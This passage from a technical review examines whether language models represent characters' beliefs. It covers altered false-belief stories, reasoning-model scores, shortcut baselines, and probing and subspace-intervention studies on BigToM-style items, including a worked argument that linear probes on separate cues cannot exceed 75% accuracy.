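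Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, expanded Ullman's handful of cases into a test set of 183 questions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but picked up hints from its owner. Kosinski's stories all involved false beliefs, so Shapira and colleagues wrote true-belief counterparts for the label stories. They also wrote up to four alterations of each original story.

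On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly, and it scored 83% when someone the character trusts told her about the move. But it scored 0% when the containers were transparent and when the object sat in plain view on top of the containers instead of inside them. An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 67% and 71% on those two alterations, respectively. Guessing between two plausible answers would give a score of about 50%, so a score of zero means GPT-4 reliably gave the answer that would have been right in the unaltered story.

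Shapira and colleagues give a simpler example with ordinary containers. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. If the story says that Natalie left before the move and returned afterwards, ChatGPT correctly predicts that she will look in box A. If the story never mentions her leaving, ChatGPT still predicts box A and explains that she did not see the move, although the story opens with both women in the same room. The model seems to have matched the story to the Sally-Anne story and answered as if Natalie had left.

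They also compared Kosinski's stories with ToMi questions rewritten as sentences to complete. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on the ToMi ones, even without the second-order questions. Text-davinci-003 scored 87% and 21%. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The 21% matches a joint score in the paper's appendix that requires the model to answer every question about a story correctly. On average, the same model answered 62% of the first-order questions correctly.

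Shapira and colleagues offer tentative explanations for the errors. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their text may favour the surprising continuation, and a model trained to be helpful may treat a label as important simply because the story mentions it. They also suggest that the models do reasonably well on true-belief label stories because the right answer is usually the last thing mentioned. Some alterations test more than theory of mind. Hu and colleagues warn that adversarial examples can turn a test of mental-state reasoning into one of general reasoning, and Shapira and colleagues concede that a transparent container requires some knowledge of physics. These objections apply less to the example of Natalie's ring.

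### Reasoning models

Newer models do better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, because the originals might be in the training data. They tested models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude, and tested Claude again with the reasoning switched off. On the ten items that remain after excluding the transparent-container and in-to-on alterations, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% of the marks without it.

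GPT-5 earned half marks for the transparent containers, and every other score on those two alterations was zero. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. But in one failed trial, the phrase "classic false belief task" appears in Claude's reasoning summary before the usual answer, which looks more like recognising a template. De Haan and colleagues reject that explanation for this case but accept that they can't rule out spurious correlations everywhere. The models tested were from 2025, and current ones may no longer fail on the same items.

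They also reprint separate scores for true-belief and false-belief questions, which Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 on a paraphrased version of ToMi. These scores make the evidence of improvement less clear.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
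| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's score rose from mediocre to nearly perfect on false-belief questions and fell from mediocre to terrible on true-belief questions, leaving its average unchanged. A growing tendency to name the original location would produce this pattern. o1 didn't show the same trade-off, since its true-belief score rose with more reasoning while its false-belief score barely changed. Still, a false-belief score of 99.5% is weak evidence by itself that a model tracks beliefs.

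These results are weaker evidence about what probes would find than one might expect, in either direction. A reasoning model writes out its inference before answering, so the inference may not exist in the activations at the end of the story, where Zhu and colleagues trained their probes. Better answers from such a model therefore don't show that a probe at that point would find a belief. Fragile answers don't show that a model fails to represent the belief, either, since Zhu and colleagues claim that Mistral represents it and then answers from the facts. The groups that altered the stories also mostly tested closed models, whose activations outsiders can't record.

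The altered stories do establish that the standard format encourages pattern matching, and that accuracy on unaltered stories can't reveal it. Both points apply to probes as much as to models' answers.

### Simple baselines trained on the text

Soubki and Rambow propose a check that is closer to probing. They reviewed 16 recent studies that introduced theory-of-mind tests. Almost all included a check for problems in the data that people would notice, but fewer than half included one for patterns that only a machine might exploit. Every study that reported a model outperforming people lacked the second kind of check. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 16 studies and uses guesses for missing human scores in four of them. Researchers who look for shortcuts may also write harder questions.

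To check a dataset, they recommend training a small, old model on it. If a model with little general ability gets nearly everything right, the dataset is either easy or full of exploitable patterns. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base, which have between 110 and 250 million parameters, on four datasets and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the small trained models |
|---|---|
| FANToM, yes/no questions | 65.8% |
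| FANToM, multiple choice | 49.3% |
| Common-ToM | 61.3% |
| SimpleToM, three question types | 96.6% to 100% |
| BigToM, initial belief not stated | 96.7% |
| BigToM, initial belief stated | 92.8% |

The BigToM rows matter most because nearly all the probing results that support the first view come from that dataset. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned on BigToM can't use patterns specific to it when answering, unless the dataset was in its earlier training data. A probe, like these small models, is trained on labelled BigToM stories, so it can learn those patterns. The best probes for the protagonist label reach about 80% accuracy, well below what the small models achieve from the text. The comparison is loose, since the small models answered two-choice questions and the probes classified statements, but it does mean that 80% accuracy is not high enough to imply a sophisticated representation.

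There are two reasons to be cautious about the 96.7%. Unless the cross-validation keeps all the items from one BigToM template together, a model trains on near copies of its test stories. Fine-tuning also adjusts the whole network, which could learn to do some real inference within the dataset's narrow range of stories. Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that their baseline can indicate a problem without identifying it, and that simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression on word features, would have strengthened the case study.

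### Shortcuts learned in training

If shortcuts work on theory-of-mind datasets, a model trained on one dataset should improve on that dataset but not on others. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested this by using reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the size of the Mistral model that Zhu and colleagues probed. The model received a reward for each correct answer and a small one for using the required format. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions on different combinations of three datasets, using 900 examples from each dataset, and tested every version on held-out material.

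Training on FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, raised accuracy on that dataset from 27% to 91.5%. Training on HiToM, which extends the Sally-Anne template to beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, raised accuracy on HiToM from 44% to 83%. On OpenToM, which none of the models were trained on, the trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, while the original model scored 59% when prompted to reason step by step. Training only on a third dataset, ExploreToM, lowered accuracy on FANToM to 14.5%.

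Failure to transfer has other possible explanations. OpenToM includes questions that need a further inference, such as whether a character thinks a container has become fuller, and 900 examples may be too few to teach a general skill. The results within HiToM are harder to explain in these ways. Training covered orders one to three, where "order" means the number of nested beliefs in the question.

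| Order of belief | Untrained, step-by-step prompt | Trained on HiToM |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

After training, the model did best on the most deeply nested questions, which it had never been trained on, and worst on the simplest. A system that worked through the beliefs one at a time should do worse on longer chains. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned statistical patterns in the dataset. One possible pattern, which these scores don't test, is that an early location is a safer guess when the chain has more characters, because at least one of them is more likely to have missed the later moves.

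Other researchers had reported that the same kind of training improves theory of mind, and Sarangi and Salam's scores on the training datasets would have supported that conclusion. Only the held-out tests and the breakdown by order gave evidence against it. Sarangi and Salam did not train a probe, but researchers who tested one only on items from its own dataset would likewise lack that evidence.

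### Whether a probe uses the cues

The main reply to this view is that a probe does not necessarily use a cue just because it is available. Fine-tuning a small model can show that the text of BigToM predicts the answers, but this must be true of any story that lets a reader work out the answer. To show that a probe relies on a surface cue, one has to identify the cue and show that the probe's output changes with it.

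Layout cues predict Noor's belief poorly in the coffee shop story. Oat milk comes first and almond milk later whether or not Noor sees the swap, and the two versions differ only in the sentence about what she perceives. A probe that checked whether the statement names the later milk would predict the oracle label instead of Noor's belief. Story length and exit sentences don't help much either, because BigToM has no fixed exit sentence and each story has a counterpart of almost the same length. The cues that undermined the early question-answering datasets therefore can't by themselves explain the results of Zhu and colleagues' protagonist probe.

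A probe could still use the wording of the perception sentence, but it would have to combine that wording with the milk named in the statement. "Almond" is right if Noor saw the swap and wrong if she didn't, and the reverse holds for "oat". If the activations recorded these two facts only separately, no weighted sum of them could classify more than three of the four items correctly, and a logistic regression on balanced data would do no better than chance. BERT can learn to combine the two facts during fine-tuning, but a linear probe can't. Mistral's best heads average 78%, so Mistral itself has probably done some of the combining.

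The reply is weaker for Jamali and colleagues, because they label each story as true-belief or false-belief, and predicting that label doesn't require combining cues. A character's exit, a longer story or a phrase like "without his knowledge" could reveal the label on its own.

Even for BigToM, the reply only rules out the simplest shortcuts. A language model's layers combine information from different words, so an activation might encode "a negated perception sentence, followed by a statement about the original milk" without representing anything about Noor. Within BigToM, that combination predicts the protagonist label as well as her belief does. Two other versions of the story would help distinguish a representation of her belief from this shortcut: the storeroom version, which omits the sentence about what Noor did not see, and one that keeps the negation but has her find out anyway.

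## The view that probes find a contrast with reality, not a mind

On the third view, a probe for Noor's belief detects a contrast between what is true according to that belief and what is true in fact. The model would also compute this contrast for a photograph, a painting or a supposition, which can also differ from reality.

The labels in BigToM can't rule this out. Call anything that represents the pitcher's contents a record, whether it is Noor's belief or a photograph of a contents list. Let $r$ be 1 if a statement is true in fact and 0 if it isn't. Let $d$ be 1 if the record differs from the facts, and let $p$ be 1 if the statement is true according to the record. With only two kinds of milk in the story,

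$$p = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } d = 0 \\ 1 - r & \text{if } d = 1 \end{cases}$$

When the record is Noor's belief, $p$ is the protagonist label and $r$ is the oracle label. The equation is the same for the photograph, although that story involves no beliefs.

Jamali and colleagues decoded $d$ when they classified trials as true-belief or false-belief, so their probe could have succeeded on a model that registered only that something was out of date. A linear probe for $p$ can't work from $r$ and $d$ alone, because no weighted sum of them separates the two values of $p$. But a probe that sorts items into all four combinations could, since the combinations form the corners of a square and a straight line can cut off each corner. This may be why steering Mistral along the joint direction helped when steering along the protagonist direction didn't. The joint direction may have pushed the activations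 towards representing that something was out of date.

In the narrow version of this view, the variable marks records that were once accurate but no longer are. In the broad version, it marks any context that a text sets apart from reality, including a painting that shows a flower as purple when the flower was never purple.

### Beliefs and photographs in children

In *When representations conflict with reality* (1990), developmental psychologist Deborah Zaitchik tested whether three-year-olds fail the false-belief task because they misunderstand minds. She designed a task with the same structure that used another kind of record instead of beliefs. If misunderstanding minds were the reason, the children should do well on it.

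In one of her puppet shows, Bert photographs a rubber duck on a bed, and Ernie then puts the duck back in the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks where the duck is in the picture. As in the Sally-Anne task, an object moves from one location to another, and a record of the first location doesn't reflect the move. The right answer also conflicts with what the child can see, but the child doesn't have to work out what anyone thinks.

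The photograph questions were no easier than the belief questions. In one experiment, four-year-olds answered 94% of the belief questions correctly but only 72% of the photograph questions, even though Zaitchik had first reminded them where the object was when the puppets took the picture. She also tried a task without any record, in which one toy drops down a tube and a second toy gets stuck at the top. Three-year-olds correctly said which toy was where 84% of the time, so they could keep track of two objects. Zaitchik suggested that beliefs are hard for young children because they are representations that can conflict with reality, not because they are mental. The third view makes a similar claim about language models.

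However, similar scores don't establish a shared mechanism. Other psychologists later gave three- and four-year-olds matched versions of both tasks. The tasks were equally hard on average, but a child's score on one did little to predict their score on the other. Children answered better when their attention was drawn to the back of the photograph, but not when it was drawn to the person with the false belief.

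The photograph also differs from the belief because it isn't really false. It correctly shows where the duck was when Bert took it, whereas Sally is wrong about where the chocolate is now. If a model handles the two differently, this could be the reason.

Neuroscientists use the same comparison to find brain regions involved in theory of mind. As *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes, they look for regions that are active when a person reads false-belief stories but not when the person reads about pictures containing false information. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applies the method to language models, using ten stories of each kind to select units. Only the false-belief stories involve people, so a unit selected this way might respond to the presence of a character rather than to beliefs.

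A closer comparison would use two nearly identical stories. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023) includes a story in which the wind blows an apple off a tree while a photograph of it is developing. This is nearly the same as Jamali and colleagues' trial about Ned, except that it leaves him out. The photograph is as outdated as Ned's belief. If a probe trained on trials like Ned's also classified the photograph as "false belief", that would be good evidence for the third view.

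### Attention heads that matter for both

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026) compared how the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represents beliefs and photographs. Its matched sets of prompts varied what an agent believed, the state of the world and the correct answer. This matters because all three tend to change together in an ordinary false-belief story.

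Sahin used causal mediation analysis and representational similarity analysis. The first replaces the output of one part of the model with its output on a different prompt and measures the effect on the answer. The second compares activations to see which prompts the model represents similarly. If an attention head responds similarly whenever a record is out of date, regardless of the right answer, it probably tracks the mismatch between the record and reality.

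One group of heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation differed from the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was an agent's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the word for the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting such mismatches. Sahin also concludes that the results count against the model using a specialised mechanism for minds or relying on memorised stories.

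This is the most direct evidence for the narrow version of the view, but it comes from an undergraduate thesis about a single model. Theses don't go through a journal's peer review, and results like these can depend on the choice of prompts, so it would be unwise to rely much on this one until someone repeats it in other models. Even if the heads matter in both conditions, they may not matter equally, and other heads may matter only for beliefs.

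### One subspace for beliefs, paintings and the past

The evidence for the broad version covers more models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models short texts about an object with two colours. In one, the first sentence says a cup is really blue, the second says a painting shows it as green, and the third just mentions the cup again. They wrote versions for nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, movies, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. In the belief version, a named person believes the cup is green. They randomised the order of the first two sentences.

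They wanted to know whether the model selects the green cup in the same way in each context. For this they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small part of an activation that controls the answer. The model processes two texts, and the researchers replace part of the activation $h$ from one with the corresponding part from the other, the donor:

$$h' = h + R R^{\top} (h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

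The $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a $k$-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Training adjusts only $R$, so that the swap makes the model give the colour from the donor's context. A swap can change the answer by accident, so each trained subspace was compared with a random one of the same size.

In the main test, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to others. They summarised the result as a transfer index:

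$$T = \frac{f_{\text{cross}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{within}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

Here each $f$ is the share of answers that switched to the intended colour when using a subspace trained on another kind of context ($f_{\text{cross}}$), a subspace trained on the same kind ($f_{\text{within}}$), or a random subspace. An index of 0 means the trained subspace did no better than a random one on a new kind of context, and 1 means it worked as well there as on the kind it was trained on. Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a single mechanism.

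| Model | Same kind of context | Other kinds | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | about 92% | 0.885 (0.882–0.889) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.711 (0.662–0.741) |

Random subspaces switched only 28% to 38% of answers. A subspace trained on beliefs could therefore control the model's answers about hypotheticals, and vice versa. Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals or possibilities was slightly better than the usual transfer between unrelated kinds, so beliefs weren't an outlier. A subspace trained on the past even worked on the future. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and two of the three models fell below it in at least one run, but all three were far above the random level.

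One result fits the view less well. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred worse than the others in all three models, although paintings are the items in the set most similar to Zaitchik's photograph.

Simple probes also suggest less sharing between contexts than the learned subspaces do. When Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell one kind of context from reality and tested it on the others, it scored only about 0.60 in Qwen and Pythia, and 0.76 in Falcon3. A probe for beliefs might therefore fail on paintings even if beliefs and paintings depend on the same subspace, because the probe could be using a direction specific to beliefs.

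The design also has a more basic limitation, because each text in the transfer test offers a choice between reality and one alternative. A subspace that encoded only "the colour that isn't the real one" would therefore transfer too. Distinguishing it from a marker for beliefs would require a text in which a belief and a painting disagree with each other as well as with reality. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the model would then use separate subspaces to select the believed colour and the painted one.

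They did test some competing contexts in larger models. If Alice used to believe the cup was blue but now believes it is red, the model has to distinguish her past belief from her present one. The subspaces that selected each belief had no effect on each other, so the model had more than a general marker for "not real". But the training rewarded each subspace for picking out what distinguished the two beliefs, so some separation is unsurprising.

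### Stated beliefs and inferred beliefs

In the transfer test, the text states what the person believes. In BigToM's forward-belief stories, the model must infer the belief from what Noor saw, which is harder and more interesting. The transfer results therefore concern how a model keeps a belief separate from the facts, not how it infers the belief.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied inferred beliefs separately in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Qwen2.5-3B was correct 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw acted first or last. Pythia-2.8b's accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw acted first, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either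 order. Three models with about seven billion parameters answered correctly regardless of order.

Steele and colleagues used the same three small models in the transfer test, so most of the evidence for a shared subspace comes from models that can't reliably infer a belief from what somebody saw. Some of this weakness may come from the prompt, because four worked examples removed the effect of order in Qwen2.5-3B. But when that model had to choose between a stated belief and reality, it learned a strategy that depended on order from the same examples. For the transfer study, Steele and colleagues list a control that crosses sentence order with the context in question, but they report no result for it.

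In the larger models, stated and inferred beliefs are linked. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer 99% of the time. Subspaces trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, with 74% to 97% of their usual effect in the base models. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on inferred beliefs almost completely controlled inferred facts about a painting.

This result supports the third view less strongly than it appears to, because those subspaces act at the word for the colour, where the model seems to store colours in the same way whatever they describe. A subspace trained there on beliefs had 87% to 95% of its usual effect on answers about reality. The subspace stores a colour in both contexts, so it can't explain how the model separates beliefs from facts. The model does this at the question, where Steele and colleagues found nearly perpendicular subspaces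 for selecting the belief and selecting the truth.

An ordinary probe trained at the colour word in the instruction-tuned 7B model could tell a colour in a belief clause from a colour in a reality clause with 100% accuracy. But the subspace that controls the answer at that word doesn't distinguish them. A researcher who relied on the probe might easily look for the mechanism in the wrong place.

### Ordering identifiers and lookbacks

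Several of these results involve the order of events. A model may need to encode that order to work out what a character believes, though earlier work treated it mostly as a source of shortcuts. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this computation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Sahin studied.

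In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering identifier, a code for whether it came first or second among its kind. It copies the identifiers for Bob and the jar to the word "beer", which has its own identifier as the first drink.

When asked what Bob believes the jar contains, the model copies the identifiers for Bob and the jar to the end of the prompt. Attention heads use them to find the matching drink's identifier, a step Prakash and colleagues call the binding lookback. The model then uses that identifier to retrieve the word "beer", a step they call the answer lookback.

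The test of the second step in the 70B Llama model used two stories. The answer to the question was coffee in the first story and tea in the second, which had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. Copying the last token's activation from the second story into the first after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the activation already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which wasn't the right answer to either story. The copied activation must have contained the position of the drink, and the model looked up the drink at that position in the first story.

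A model can therefore encode order without using it as a shortcut. A model that always names the first drink changes its answer when the sentences are reversed, but one that uses ordering identifiers to look up the drink gives the same answer, because the identifiers change with the sentences. A probe could still use an identifier as a shortcut to predict the protagonist label in BigToM, where the original milk always comes before the new milk. The probe would then fail on stories with a different order, even if the model still computed the belief correctly.

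The lookbacks also fit the third view, because models use ordering identifiers in sentences that aren't about minds, such as "The cup is blue and the bowl is green". The basic stories also contain no false beliefs. Bob knows what he put in the jar, and if asked what he thinks is in Carla's cup, the model should answer "unknown". It can get this right by tracking who filled which container.

Another mechanism may be more specific to perspective. When the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates an additional identifier for that relation and uses it to retrieve information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues call this the visibility lookback. They can't determine exactly what it retrieves, because two characters aren't enough to tell the possibilities apart. A security camera pointed at Carla would need a similar link, so a test with a camera could show whether the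 mechanism is specific to people.

### Whether belief tracking has to be specific to minds

If a model uses the same variable to represent what Noor believes and what a photograph shows, whether it tracks beliefs depends partly on what "tracking beliefs" means.

A defender of the first view could reply that people also use the same mechanisms for different tasks. A reader presumably uses the same memory for where Sally left her chocolate as for a shopping list. An accountant who adds up wages is keeping track of wages, even though she uses the same arithmetic for rent. Similarly, a general mechanism could track Noor's belief whenever the model applies it to what she saw, as long as the result changes when she sees something different. The larger Qwen models pass a version of this test with Carol and the painters.

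The opposing argument is that people also seem to have a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. Some brain regions respond only to the false-belief stories, and some autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief one. If "theory of mind" refers to whatever explains these differences, a mechanism that treats beliefs and photographs alike is at most one component of it.

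Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, define theory of mind as having a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembles the human one. By this standard, a language model could use the same mechanism for photographs as for beliefs and still have a theory of mind, but it would have to do more than report what a character believes. Steele and colleagues ask only for the colour of an object in their texts, and they say that their tests don't cover predicting actions from beliefs.

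The disagreement is partly about words, but the definitions lead to different tests. If a coworker lies to Noor about a carton she has never seen, her belief is false from the start, so a mechanism that only detects outdated records would miss it. A belief also affects what its holder does. Noor's belief and the photograph may both represent the pitcher as containing oat milk, but only Noor, who wants to give her customer an oat milk cappuccino, will serve the wrong drink.

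## Which labels can be predicted from cues alone

A probe's accuracy is evidence about beliefs only if surface cues couldn't produce the same accuracy. For the coffee shop story, the wording of the four items is enough to work out exactly which labels the cues can predict. Zhu and colleagues print the items but don't do this calculation.

The items differ in two ways. Let $s$ be +1 if the text says Noor "sees" the swap and −1 if it says she "does not see" it. Let $b$ be +1 if the statement names the final milk (almond) and −1 if it names the initial milk (oat).

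| Story | Statement names | $s$ | $b$ | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond | +1 | +1 | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat | +1 | −1 | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond | −1 | +1 | false | true |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat | −1 | −1 | true | false |

If we code true as +1 and false as −1, the oracle label equals $b$ and the protagonist label equals the product $sb$, so a statement is true according to Noor if $s$ and $b$ agree.

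### The oracle label

The oracle label does not depend on whether Noor saw the swap. If the activations record $b$, a linear probe can get every item right.

The model may not need to follow the events to work out $b$. Before the statement, the story mentions oat milk three times: the customer asks for it, Noor pours it and the coworker removes it. It mentions almond milk only once. A rule that labels a statement true if it names the milk mentioned less often would get all four items right, without using the order of events or the contents of the pitcher.

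The word count is a poor guide to the oracle label in other BigToM stories, so it may not explain how Pythia-70M, a tiny model, reached 95% on that label. Among the first nine stories that Zhu and colleagues print as examples of successful steering, three mention the initial state more often, four mention the final state more often, and two have no clear leader. In one of the four, a baker takes a bag from the spot where she keeps powdered sugar, but her assistant has put flour there. The story mentions the sugar twice and the flour three times.

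Order is a better cue, because in seven of the nine stories the last words about the object's state describe its final state. In the other two, the statement about the final state contains a word that doesn't appear in the story. For example, an octopus reveals that an oyster has no pearl, and the statement calls the oyster "empty".

A probe might be able to predict the label without the story. In these stories, the event that changes the object is nearly always a mishap for the protagonist. For example, a monkey eats the mangoes, a cat crushes the tomatoes, and the flowers wilt overnight. The statement that is actually true is therefore usually the one that reports something going wrong. In eight of the nine stories, someone who saw only the two statements could probably guess which was true. The flour story is the exception, and the almond milk story would be another.

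This is only a suspicion, because the researchers selected these nine stories for a different reason and they aren't a representative sample of the 200. One could test it by training a probe on the statements without the stories. If the probe scored close to 95%, the high oracle accuracies would be little evidence that a model keeps track of the facts. The protagonist label doesn't have this problem, because each statement is true according to Noor in one version of the story and false in the other.

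### The protagonist label

A linear probe that had access only to the separate cues would compute a score $w_s s + w_b b + c$ and answer "true" if the score was positive. To get both of the true items right, it would need

$$w_s + w_b + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_s - w_b + c > 0.$$

Adding these gives $c > 0$. To get both of the false items right, it would need

$$w_s - w_b + c < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_s + w_b + c < 0,$$

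which gives $c < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, so the probe must get at least one item wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 75%.

Some weights reach 75% accuracy. The score $s + b - 1$ is positive only if Noor sees the swap and the statement names almond milk, which is right for the first three rows of the table and wrong for the last. But logistic regression wouldn't produce these weights, because it minimises the cross-entropy loss rather than the number of mistakes. With all the weights at zero, the probe gives every item a probability of one half, and the average loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The score $s + b - 1$ has a higher average loss, about 1.00, because it gives the wrong label a high probability on the fourth item. Each cue occurs equally often with each label, so no small change to the zero weights reduces the loss. Since the loss is convex, this means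 that zero weights minimise it, and the probe's accuracy is 50%.

Accuracy above 75% therefore requires a feature that combines the cues, and that feature has to come from the model. This makes 75% the right threshold for Zhu and colleagues' significance tests, though they don't explain why they chose it. The average accuracies of their ten best protagonist heads range from 76.5% to 78.3%, and the lowest bound of the ten confidence intervals is 75.6%. Those intervals reflect variation between random splits of the same stories, so they don't show how accurate the heads would be on stories from another source.

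The margin over 75% is small, but the best head does about equally well on both versions of the stories, which strengthens the case. A rule that gets three of the four items right must get one version completely right and do no better than chance on the other. An accuracy between 50% and 75%, such as the roughly 60% that Bortoletto and colleagues found for Pythia-12B, is harder to interpret. It could come from a weak combined feature or from separate cues in a slightly unbalanced training set.

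### Combined features that don't represent beliefs

A feature that combines $s$ and $b$ shows that the model computed something, but not that the computation was about Noor. Models combine many things, and these two cues may just be among them.

There is some evidence that LLMs represent features like the protagonist label. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses exclusive ors (XORs), which are true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The protagonist label is the opposite of an XOR because it is true when the cues agree, but a linear probe that can predict one can also predict the other.

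The experiment used statements about which country a city is in. Half of them began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes on Llama-2-13B could predict almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although no obvious task would require a model to compute this. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%, so the combined feature came from training and not merely from passing the words through a large network.

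Replies to the post suggest several explanations. One is interference. If the same attention heads carry information about two features, the model will represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. On this explanation, the model has no use for the combination. Another reply points out that a model may need to combine features with "not" to handle negation. This possibility is more worrying for BigToM, because $s$ is usually a negation cue. A model that routinely combined "not" with other parts of a text could produce a feature that matched the protagonist label in these stories, even if it had no representation of what anyone believed.

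The effect may not be universal. One commenter combined the "Alice" cue with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes got over 90% on each feature separately but no more than 75% on the combination, though the commenter called the result preliminary. Another commenter found that Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in its training. These experiments are informal and nobody has run them on BigToM, but they make it hard to treat a score of 78% as special. Llama-2-13B's protagonist accuracy of about 80% is lower than its accuracy on the meaningless combination.

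That comparison puts the belief probes at a slight disadvantage. "Alice" and "not" are single words that stay the same across statements, whereas $b$ depends on how a statement relates to its story, and the words for the two states change between stories. Even if a model represents Noor's belief fairly well, the probe's task could still be harder than it is for the city statements.

### Predicting both labels at once

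Predicting both labels together sounds harder than predicting either alone, but it requires less of the model. Each row of the table has a different pair of labels, so the joint probe only has to identify the row. It computes a score for each of the four rows and picks the highest. Let $s'$ and $b'$ be the values of the cues in a given row, and let that row's score be

$$s's + b'b.$$

The correct row scores 2, the two rows that differ from it in one cue score 0, and the row that differs in both scores −2. The separate cues alone are therefore enough to identify the correct row every time.

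Since the row determines the protagonist label, such a probe would also give the right answer about Noor for every item, though a binary probe with the same information would be at chance. The joint probe combines the information when it compares the four scores, so the model doesn't have to.

The best joint accuracy, 79.0%, is therefore less impressive than it looks next to a chance level of 25%. If a probe on one head read $b$ with 97.5% accuracy, as probes on several of Mistral's heads do, and $s$ with 81% accuracy, it would identify the right row about 79% of the time, assuming independent errors. An accuracy of 81% on $s$ is modest, because the probe only has to detect whether a sentence says that someone "sees" or "does not see" something.

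The locations of the heads are consistent with this interpretation. Six of the ten best heads for the joint label are in layer 12 and the other four are in layers 14 to 16, while the best protagonist heads are in layer 10. If the joint probes depended on the feature that combines the cues, one might expect some overlap. But a good joint head also has to carry the oracle label, which is easiest to decode in later layers, so the lack of overlap isn't conclusive.

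Probing for $s$ would help show what a head stores. If a head stored only the separate cues, a probe could predict $s$ and $b$ but not the protagonist label. If it stored only Noor's belief and the facts, a probe could predict the protagonist label and $b$ but not $s$, because $s$ would then be the product of those two labels. The joint probe would do equally well in both cases. The accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report for the protagonist, oracle and joint labels don't distinguish these cases for the joint heads.

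The same ambiguity affects steering. The joint direction points towards statements that are true for the protagonist but false in fact, which score $-s - b$ in the formula above. It could therefore be the sum of two cue directions, one towards "does not see" and the other towards the initial state. Steering Mistral along it might make the model treat every protagonist as unaware of the event and favour the initial state. Both effects would raise accuracy on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief stories, as happened in Mistral and DeepSeek.

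One could test this by training two ordinary probes, one to predict $s$ and the other to predict $b$. If steering along the sum of their directions worked as well as steering along the joint direction, the improvement wouldn't be evidence that the model represents beliefs. If it worked much worse, the joint direction would have to contain more than the two cues.

### Accuracy below chance

Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the below-chance accuracy of protagonist probes in early layers to overfitting. They trained every probe for up to 1,000 iterations and report that the early-layer protagonist probes often overfit within the first ten.

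Overfitting alone doesn't explain accuracy below 50%. A probe that has memorised noise should be right about half the time on new items. A probe that is wrong more often than right must have learned a pattern that is reversed in the test items. In the control experiment that Bortoletto and colleagues ran with randomly permuted labels, the probes could overfit just as easily, but they scored at chance. Something about how the real labels are arranged must therefore push accuracy below chance.

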